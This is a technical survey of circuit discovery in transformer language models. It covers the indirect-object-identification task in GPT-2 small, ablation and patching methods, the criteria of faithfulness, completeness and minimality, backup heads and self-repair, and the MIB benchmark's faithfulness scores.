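# Evaluating circuit discovery: faithfulness, minimality and whether a network has one circuit per task

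## What a circuit is and how one is extracted from a language model

Circuit discovery is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs by studying its internal parts. A circuit is a small set of those parts, and the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for one task. Nobody can understand every part of a language model with a hundred million parameters, but a person might be able to understand a few dozen parts and their connections.

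Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found an early example with only two parts in a toy language model. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use it to introduce circuits in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. The model receives the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", with the surname split into word pieces, and has to continue it with "urs". The first part of the circuit records, at the position of "urs", that "D" came just before it. The second part, working at the final "D", finds the position with that record and raises the score of the word piece there. This circuit, called an induction circuit, continues any repeated sequence.

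### The running sum and the graph it yields

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes the logits through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately.

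At every position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself. Each head and each MLP block reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Rai and colleagues write the update as

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $f^{l}$ is what its MLP block adds. (Normalisation steps complicate this slightly, and most authors leave them out of the formula.)

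Because the residual stream is a running sum, the input to any component is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. In the resulting computational graph, the components are nodes and each term in a component's input is an edge. An edge is therefore one component's contribution to another's input, not a weight. An experimenter can alter an edge while every other component that takes the same output as input still receives the original.

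GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in most of this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Each head takes three separate inputs: a query from the current position, a key from each position that is matched against the query, and a value that is copied if the match succeeds. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for the graph that keeps these inputs separate. Most of these edges lead into heads. A head in layer $l$, counting from zero, can receive input from the embedding and from the 13 components in each earlier layer, or $1 + 13l$ sources. This adds up to 870 sources over the 12 layers, and with 12 heads per layer and three inputs per head, it gives 31,320 edges. The MLP blocks, which can also receive input from the heads in their own layer, add 1,014 edges, and the output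 adds 157.

Researchers can draw the graph more coarsely or finely. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list individual neurons and separate token positions among the options. A circuit containing "2% of the model" in one graph is therefore not comparable in size to a 2% circuit in another.

### The standard test task

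*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), a task that nearly everyone in the field has since used. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Choosing the name that appears only once solves the task.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and they used two name orders. If A is the indirect object (Mary) and B is the subject (John), the names in the sentence above, followed by its answer, appear in the order ABBA. If the sentence opens with "When John and Mary" instead, the order is BABA. The right answer is Mary in both cases. Testing on both orders is useful because a circuit that merely copied the first name would get every ABBA prompt right and every BABA prompt wrong.

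The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The model ranks the correct name above the other on 99.3% of prompts but gives it an average probability of only 49%. Most of the remaining probability goes to words that are neither name, whose logits aren't part of the logit difference.

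Many experiments also need a counterfactual prompt, which resembles the original but lacks the feature under study. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". Nothing in the prompt then rules out either Mary or John, and the model assigns them about equal probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of counterfactual matters because the experiment can detect only components that react to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the first two names picks out components that track position, while replacing all the names picks out a wider set. Neither change reveals the components that register that a name is due next, because a name is due in both prompts.

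### Ablation, and one patching experiment

To learn whether a component or an edge matters, researchers replace its activation (the vector it produces on a given input) and look at the output. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the average activation over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation, also called interchange or counterfactual ablation, puts in the activation that the same component had on another prompt.

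Researchers disagree about what should replace an ablated activation. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and considered zero arbitrary, since later components may depend on the average activation as a constant offset. They instead used the mean activation over prompts with the same template but three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar while removing the repeated name. Conmy and colleagues preferred resampling, arguing that zeros and means both push the model into states that no real text produces.

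In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) instead defend zero ablation as the strictest test. On IOI, they measured a cosine similarity of 0.996 between what an edge carries on the original and counterfactual prompts, where 1 means the same direction. They conclude that an edge "removed" by resampling still delivers much of the original information. A circuit tested this way therefore has to supply only what differs between the two prompts. The similarity alone does not show that the edge still carries the answer, because two prompts that differ by a name should produce nearly identical activations except in the part that concerns the name.

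Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with activations from another. Wang and colleagues used it to study four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that seemed to steer later heads away from the repeated name in a prompt. They wanted to know whether these heads passed on which name was repeated or where it first appeared. They took a prompt in the order "Mary and John … John" and made a second version in the order "John and Mary … John", which keeps the same repeated name but changes its first position. They ran the model on the second version and saved the four heads' outputs. Then they ran the original prompt, replaced those heads' outputs with the saved ones and let the model recompute everything downstream.

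The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, which means the model now favoured John. The four heads must therefore have carried information about position. When the team changed the names at random and kept the positions, the difference fell only to 2.45, and when they inverted both signals it fell to −3.16. The identity of the name therefore also affects the output, but less than position does.

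Patching one component at a time can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that works if either A or B works. Corrupting only A or only B leaves C working, so neither looks necessary, even though the model uses both.

### Running a circuit on its own

Testing a whole circuit is the same operation on a larger scale. The experimenter feeds in the original prompt, lets the circuit's edges carry whatever the current run produces, and ablates all the others. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a component $v$ as

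$$\sum_{u \to v} \left( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \right)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge included, this is the ordinary model. With none, it is the model run on the counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is the name for how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the full model's.

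Logit difference is one way to make that comparison. The other common one is the KL divergence, which covers the entire vocabulary. If the full model gives token $y$ the probability $P(y)$ and the circuit gives it $Q(y)$, then

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Logit difference and KL divergence can disagree badly. Suppose the full model gives Mary 50%, John 10% and a single other word 40%, while the circuit gives them 5%, 1% and 94%. Mary is five times as probable as John in both cases, so the circuit scores perfectly on logit difference, but the KL divergence is about 1.04, which is large. Whether that counts against the circuit depends on how the task is defined. Yu and colleagues object that KL divergence penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda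 trust logit difference most when measures conflict, partly because it leaves out components that raise the logits of both names together. Conmy and colleagues favour KL divergence because a circuit can overshoot the full model's logit difference, for instance by omitting heads that work against the right answer, whereas KL divergence can't fall below zero.

### How the main methods choose edges

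Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, working backwards from the output over many patching experiments. Conmy and colleagues automated that search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts with the full graph and moves from the output towards the input. At each component, it patches each incoming edge in turn with its counterfactual value and measures the KL divergence from the full model. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

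ACDC is greedy and never restores a deleted edge. If either of two edges is sufficient on its own, ACDC deletes the one it tests first, because removing it causes no change, and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit therefore depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results on one task. The method is also slow because it tests every edge separately.

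Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those tests with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the original prompt and once on the counterfactual, then compute gradients in a single backward pass. An edge's score is the change in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the slope of the performance measure with respect to that activation:

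$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

EAP keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. These scores are rough linear approximations of the true patching effects. On a task of completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in those effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP still matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. It cannot use KL divergence as its metric, because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when the model runs unaltered, so its gradients there are also zero.

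The same problem can affect a single edge under any measure, if the curve is flat at the original prompt and steep a little further off. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG (IG stands for "integrated gradients"), which averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts' embeddings. Five blends were enough in practice. With this change, KL divergence also works as the measure. To build a circuit from the scores, they used a greedy search instead of taking the highest-scoring edges, then removed any components left without an incoming or outgoing connection.

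Both versions of EAP score each edge with the rest of the model intact, so they miss how the importance of one edge depends on which others remain. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and introduces Edge Pruning, a method that chooses all the edges together. It freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that blends the edge's original activation with its counterfactual one. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty pushes the number of edges kept down to a target. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1. On IOI with many templates, Edge Pruning found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at equal faithfulness. On CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, it matched the full model's performance on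 a logic task with fewer than 0.04% of them.

DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, also trains masks, but a closed mask sets the edge to zero. It can mask individual weights too. The three terms of its training objective reward the circuit for giving the full model's answer, penalise the number of open masks, and push the answers of the complement (everything outside the circuit) towards pure guessing. On IOI, the edges-only version kept 2.97% of GPT-2 small's edges and answered every test prompt correctly. A circuit that still does the task with all other edges set to zero is called a standalone circuit, or a sheaf in some papers. Yu and colleagues built DiscoGP because circuits found by patching are often not standalone.

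### One circuit or several

Researchers usually compare two circuits for the same task by computing their overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either. If one circuit has 6 edges, the other has 5 and they share 3, then there are 8 distinct edges and the IoU is 3/8, or 37.5%. Interpreting the IoU requires knowing the circuits' sizes. A 100-edge circuit contained entirely in a 1,000-edge circuit scores only 10%, and two random selections of 5% of a model's edges would score about 2.6% by chance.

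For a long time, few people had reason to compare circuits for the same task in the same model, because a discovery method normally returns one subgraph. Researchers write about "the IOI circuit", and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this presumes there is a single stable circuit to find. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) dispute that presumption and report IOI circuits that work equally well but share hardly any edges. The discovery methods can't settle the matter, since they all search for some small set of edges that reproduces the output, and more than one set might do that. A small circuit that works may therefore be the way the model does the task or only one of several.

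## The first criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality in a hand-found circuit

Researchers have suspected that a working circuit may be only one of several since the case study that introduced the IOI task. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name, removed the heads that seemed to write the answer, and found that the model still did the task almost as well as before. They proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, which they called faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Researchers still use these names, though not always with the original meanings.

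### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues explain the model's behaviour as a procedure with three steps: find the names in the prompt, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as carrying this out and sorted them into seven classes. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the classes work like this:

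| Class | Heads | Where they act and where they look | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | from "went" back to the first "John" | record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | from the second "John" to the first | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | from the second "John" to "went" | produce the same signal by another route |
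| S-inhibition | 4 | from the final "to" to the second "John" | steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | from the final "to" to "Mary" | raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | from the final "to" to "Mary" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | from the final "to" to various names | raise the right name's logit, mostly once the name movers are gone |

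The team found the name movers first. One head at a time, they replaced only what the head sends directly to the output with what it sends on a prompt with three unrelated names. A few late heads had nearly all the effect. Three of them push the output towards the correct answer, and on average they place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, the team passed the representations of many names through each head's weights and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name itself was in the top five more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers push the output away from the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

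Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads now wrote the name. Of the heads that did not already belong to a class, they kept the eight with the largest effects, using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary. Four of these behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one attends more to "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

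The circuit contains no MLP blocks because the team searched only among attention heads. All 12 MLP blocks still run intact whenever the 26-head circuit runs, and they affect its performance. In a separate test, knocking out all the MLP blocks after the first took the logit difference to −1.1.

### Three formulas and a search

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ runs and the other heads are mean-ablated, and let $F(M)$ be the same score for the full model $M$. The sign $\setminus$ means "without". Wang and colleagues' criteria are then:

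- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** for every subset $K \subseteq C$, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
- **Minimality:** for every part $v \in C$ there is some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Completeness means that the circuit and the model perform similarly when the same set of components $K$ is removed from both. If the model has a backup component that the circuit lacks, removing some choice of $K$ will make the circuit fail while the model still works. Minimality means that every component in the circuit affects its performance under some condition, though not necessarily when all the other components are present.

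Faithfulness takes one comparison. Completeness and minimality involve subsets of the circuit because a backup component's role becomes visible only after the component it replaces is removed, and nobody knows beforehand which components those are. A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million. A single subset $K$ that fails the test refutes completeness, but confirming completeness requires checking every subset. Minimality can be confirmed by finding, for each head, one $K$ that shows the head matters, but showing that a head is useless requires a full search.

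On faithfulness, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. Later measurements give different figures, depending on the ablation. For completeness, Wang and colleagues first tried random subsets and whole classes of heads as $K$, and every gap was small. They then built $K$ greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own definition. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret them.

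Every head passed the minimality test, at a threshold of 1% of the original logit difference. Some passed by a wide margin. For example, removing head 7.9 (layer 7, head 9, counting from zero) after the other three S-inhibition heads cuts the score from 0.92 to 0.24. The backup head 9.0 barely passed, since removing it after all the other name-moving heads, positive and negative, lowers the score only from 0.45 to 0.41. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a head can also pass if removing it raises the score. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two, for instance, raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

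Wang and colleagues also scored a deliberately naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative name movers and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads. Its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, making it more faithful than the 26-head circuit at half the size. Two of the omissions probably offset each other. Removing the negative name movers from the 26-head circuit raises its score to 4.07, which would make up for the missing backups. The naive circuit does worse only on completeness. When the team knocked out random sets or whole classes of heads, the model's score fell far less than the naive circuit's, although the greedy search found equally large gaps between the model and each circuit.

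### Two heads, either of which suffices

A smaller example shows exactly how the criteria conflict. Suppose only two heads in a model, A and B, matter for a task, and either can do it alone. Let $F$ be 1 if at least one of them is working and 0 otherwise.

The circuit {A} is faithful, since $F(\{A\}) = F(M) = 1$, but it is not complete. If we remove $K = \{A\}$ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 1. By symmetry, {B} is also faithful and incomplete.

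The circuit {A, B} passes all three tests. It contains everything relevant, so it matches the model whenever the same heads are removed from both. It is also minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense. Removing A alone doesn't change the score, but once $K = \{B\}$ has been removed, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0. The same holds for B with $K = \{A\}$. If the test removed each head only from the full circuit, both would look useless.

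A different rule, picking the smallest faithful circuit, rejects {A, B} because it has one head too many. It accepts both {A} and {B} and doesn't distinguish between them. Requiring every part to matter is therefore different from requiring the circuit to be as small as possible, and the two requirements select different circuits wherever a model has redundancy. The original minimality criterion requires every part to matter, but many later benchmarks reward small size instead, often under the same name.

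The number of equally small faithful circuits grows quickly with the number of stages. If a task has ten stages, each with two interchangeable heads, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ smallest faithful circuits of ten heads each, and some pairs share no heads. A search for the smallest circuit would return just one of them. Only the circuit with all 20 heads passes all three original tests.

### What happens when a head is removed

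How much this matters for real models depends on how common such backups are. Wang and colleagues guessed that they come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any single one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary, by finding backups in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without it. The researchers ablated one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

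Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from narrow tasks to general text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and very uneven. For the same head, repair could be near zero on one token and exceed the original contribution on another.

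Possibly 30% of the repair came from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves everything that remains a little larger. No component produces this effect, so it can't be added to a circuit as a backup. However, it does not explain the IOI backup heads, which stood out even more clearly from the rest when *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) held the normalisation fixed.

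Rushing and Nanda conclude that underestimating a component's effect seldom changes which components a circuit discovery method selects, because a few matter far more than the rest. A method may still miss borderline components, or components in narrow tasks where repair happens to be complete. IOI is close to such a task. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team held the backups at their normal outputs so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

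Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannot be detected by any method that scores components one by one in the intact model. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either has no effect. The two differ only once the main component is removed. Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect before and after removing a chosen set $S$, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup from Wang and colleagues' list above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

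This replaces the search over all subsets with one subset that the analyst has reason to suspect. For that subset, Gong and colleagues score incompleteness as

$$D(C) = \big|\,[F(M) - F(M \setminus S)] - [F(C) - F(C \setminus S)]\,\big|$$

which compares how far the model and the circuit each fall when $S$ goes. With the three name movers as $S$, a circuit without backups scored 0.47, and the documented circuit with its eight backups scored 0.30. Adding the eight heads that the new method ranked highest to the circuit without backups brought it down to 0.24. Eight random heads left it at 0.50. The hand-made list of backups was evidently not the last word, even for the one removal that had revealed them.

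Researchers dispute whether "backup" is the right description. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, in *Copy Suppression* (2023), studied the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads are promoting. When they replaced the input these heads receive from the name movers, the heads attended about equally to both names and no longer singled out "Mary". Part of the repair therefore comes from these heads suppressing "Mary" less.

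Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this explanation to self-repair in general. Instead of deleting a component, they turn its signal down by degrees. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the component's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a contrasting prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. If a backup switches on when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. They found a straight line instead:

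$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the later component's contribution to the answer, "own" is a constant and $\gamma$ is the slope. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 candidate units (mostly single neurons) fitted the law, 52 of them with a negative slope. Lines fitted at three doses predicted responses at intermediate doses fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the law, all with negative slopes. On this account, these heads already counteract the name movers' signal in the intact model, and an ablation only reduces this effect.

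The evidence for larger models comes from one task with a one-word answer, and three of the ten IOI heads did not fit. Still, the finding affects what a complete circuit should contain. A circuit meant to describe only ordinary runs could reasonably leave out a part that is inactive until another part is ablated, but it should include a head that influences every run. The backups' contribution of 0.57 before any ablation suggests that at least some of them do influence every run.

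### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, which are points where several edges enter one component. At an AND gate, the component has its effect only if all the incoming edges are intact. At an OR gate, as in the two-head example, one intact edge is enough. At an ADDER gate, each edge contributes a share of the effect.

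Which gates a method finds depends on the direction of patching. Most methods use noising: they start from a normal run, corrupt one edge at a time and keep the edges whose corruption does damage. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, restores one edge at a time and keeps the edges that bring the behaviour back. Noising exposes every edge of an AND gate, because breaking any one breaks the gate. At an OR gate, corrupting one edge does nothing while another is intact. For denoising the situation is reversed, since restoring one input of an AND gate achieves nothing and restoring one input of an OR gate is enough. Both find ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues work out what this means for the three main families of method in their usual noising form:

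| Method | AND edges found | OR edges found | ADDER edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (ACDC) | all | usually one per gate | all |
| Gradient estimates (EAP) | all | none | all |
| Trained masks (Edge Pruning) | all | usually one per gate | all |

ACDC and Edge Pruning each keep only one OR edge. Which one they keep depends on the search order in ACDC and on the masks' starting values in Edge Pruning. EAP keeps none because the gradient it measures for an OR edge is zero while the other edge is active.

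Chen and colleagues then ran each method in both directions on GPT-2 small. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two edges entering the same component. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one at AND gates, and clearly more at ADDER gates. At OR gates, removing one edge did almost no damage. The OR gates almost always joined heads from the same class in Wang and colleagues' circuit, as one would expect of interchangeable parts, while the AND gates usually joined heads from different classes.

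Combining noising and denoising also made the circuits more repeatable. Over 30 random seeds at 5,000 edges, two Edge Pruning circuits for IOI differed by about 510 more edges on average with noising alone than with both. For EAP, two circuits differed by about 15 more edges. Much of the variation between runs may therefore come from arbitrary choices at OR gates.

The labels themselves are less reliable. They require the noising and denoising circuits to be about equal in size, or ADDER edges end up in the wrong category. The proportions of the three gates also changed with the discovery method, so the labels don't reflect the model's structure alone. The combined circuits reproduced the model's output no better than the noising ones did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the combined circuits' advantage hard to demonstrate. The result follows from their own analysis, in which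 a faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate.

### Testing what is left over

Chen and colleagues measured completeness by removing the whole circuit and running the complement, as several teams had done before them. If the complement can no longer do the task, the circuit counts as complete. This takes one run instead of a search over subsets, and it avoids the worry that a sample of subsets might miss the damaging ones.

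The complement test gives the right results in the two-head example. It rejects {A}, since the model can still do the task through B after A is removed, and accepts {A, B}, since no head that can do the task remains. In the original formula, the test checks only the subset $K = C$, for which $F(C \setminus K)$ is the score of an empty circuit and $F(M \setminus K)$ is the score of the complement.

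Testing one subset out of millions can miss a good deal. If a task needs both A and B, removing A alone stops the network from doing it, so {A} passes the complement test even though it cannot do the task by itself. Chen and colleagues derive the general result that the smallest circuit that passes needs every OR edge and every ADDER edge, but only one edge from each AND gate. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues found that knocking out just the first MLP block of GPT-2 small reverses the sign of the logit difference on IOI, so that block on its own would pass as a "complete" circuit.

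Also requiring faithfulness excludes such cases, but the combined test is still not equivalent to the original criterion. Suppose a task has two stages, and the first can use head A₁ or A₂ while the second can use B₁ or B₂. The circuit {A₁, A₂, B₁} does the task. Its complement, {B₂}, can't, because it has no head for the first stage. The circuit therefore passes both tests even though it omits the backup head B₂. The original definition detects the omission with $K = \{B_1\}$, because removing B₁ breaks the circuit while the full model can still use B₂.

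### Counterexamples to the formulas

The original formulas also have gaps. Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme in the winter of 2023–24, published a set of small counterexamples on the forum LessWrong. In the most damaging one, a component A does the whole task, and two other components always output −1 and +1. The model adds up all three outputs, so the constants cancel. Removing only one constant with zero ablation spoils the sum and drops the score from 1 to 0, so each constant passes the minimality test. By the formulas, {A} and {A, −1, +1} are both faithful, complete and minimal, even though the two constants do nothing for the task.

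Niels and Iván propose calculating minimality for every subset of parts, so that the test would remove both constants together. This would expose the useless pair, but it would require checking 67 million groups of heads instead of 26 individual heads.

The example depends on zero ablation, as they partly acknowledge. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which would replace each constant output with itself. Nothing would change, so the useless parts would correctly fail the test. But the problem returns if the two outputs vary from prompt to prompt and still cancel, because the average no longer matches either output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this kind of partial cancellation between neighbouring layers during ordinary runs in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

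A second complaint is that the completeness formula includes faithfulness as a special case, because $K$ may be the empty set. Any unfaithful circuit is therefore automatically "incomplete". The circuit {A, +1} scores 0, so it counts as incomplete, and the way to make it complete is to remove a part. Gong and colleagues' version of the score avoids this overlap by comparing drops in score instead of the scores themselves, so an empty $S$ always gives zero. The circuit still appears incomplete under this version, because removing A reduces the full model's score to zero but leaves the circuit's score unchanged.

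The verdicts also depend on how finely a researcher divides the graph. If the two constants count as one component, removing it has no effect, so the full circuit is not minimal. The same circuit becomes minimal if they count as two components, although the computation has not changed. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads, so their finding that every head matters does not show that every edge between those heads matters.

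## Benchmark scores that combine performance and size

Wang and colleagues' criteria suit a single circuit that a team can study for months. They are less useful for comparing a dozen discovery methods on models with billions of parameters, because nobody can search the subsets of every circuit. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares discovery methods by the faithfulness and size of the circuits they find. This is one of its two tracks; the other covers methods for finding individual concepts in a model's activations.

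Mueller and colleagues left completeness out because nobody can compute it without already knowing every part that matters. They also doubted that running the complement was a good substitute, since removing only part of a circuit can ruin performance. They use small size as their version of minimality. In the earlier example of two heads that can each do the task alone, a method therefore gets full marks for finding one head and nothing extra for finding the other.

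### Tasks, models and hidden prompts

The circuit track has four tasks:

- IOI.
- Arithmetic, which means adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt itself states the colour.
- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions with an easy and a hard half.

Mueller and colleagues picked IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them heavily, and the other two tasks because researchers had not. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark includes only the 11 combinations in which the model can do the task, since looking for a mechanism makes little sense otherwise. All four models can do IOI, but only Llama can do arithmetic or the hard half of ARC. A fifth model contains a planted circuit, so the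 correct circuit is known.

Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactuals, which keeps the evaluation consistent. For IOI, the circuit track swaps the name in the second clause. In the sentence about Mary and John at the store, "John gave a drink to" becomes "Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer changes from Mary to John.

Researchers discover circuits on public training prompts and tune their methods on public validation prompts. To get an official score, they upload either their circuits or a score for every edge, and the benchmark's organisers evaluate the submission on a private test set. The private IOI prompts use names, places and objects that do not appear in the public ones. The private test set has 1,000 prompts for IOI but only 50 for the colour questions.

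### Faithfulness as a ratio

MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the counterfactual one. The empty circuit $\varnothing$ has every edge ablated, which amounts to running the model on the counterfactual prompt. A circuit that does no better than this gets 0, and a circuit with the full model's logit difference gets 1.

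On IOI the empty circuit actively prefers the wrong name, since that name is correct in the counterfactual. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 3 logits and the empty circuit favours the other by 3. A circuit that favours the right name by 1.5 then has

$$f = \frac{1.5 + 3}{3 + 3} = 0.75$$

and one with no preference at all has $f = 0.5$. If the counterfactual had put in a third name instead, the empty circuit would score about 0 on $m$, and the same 1.5 logits would give an $f$ of only 0.5. Values of $f$ from experiments with different counterfactuals are therefore not comparable.

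$f$ can exceed 1, for instance when a circuit leaves out the negative name movers. If the circuit in this example had a logit difference of 6, $f$ would be 1.5.

Whether that is good or bad depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted the components that help the model do the task, while others wanted every component with a noticeable effect, helpful or harmful, to explain the whole algorithm, including its mistakes. Some studies searched for circuits with one goal and scored them by the other. MIB therefore has two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly circuits favour the right answer, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far they are from the full model in either direction, and 0 is best.

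### The area under a curve

Both scores belong to a discovery method and not to a single circuit. Most methods have a setting that controls how many edges to keep, and a comparison at one setting could favour whichever method happened to suit it. Mueller and colleagues instead take circuits of many sizes from each method and draw a curve of faithfulness against size. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, then

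$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR is the area under the curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$. The benchmark measures $f$ at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and estimates both areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area.

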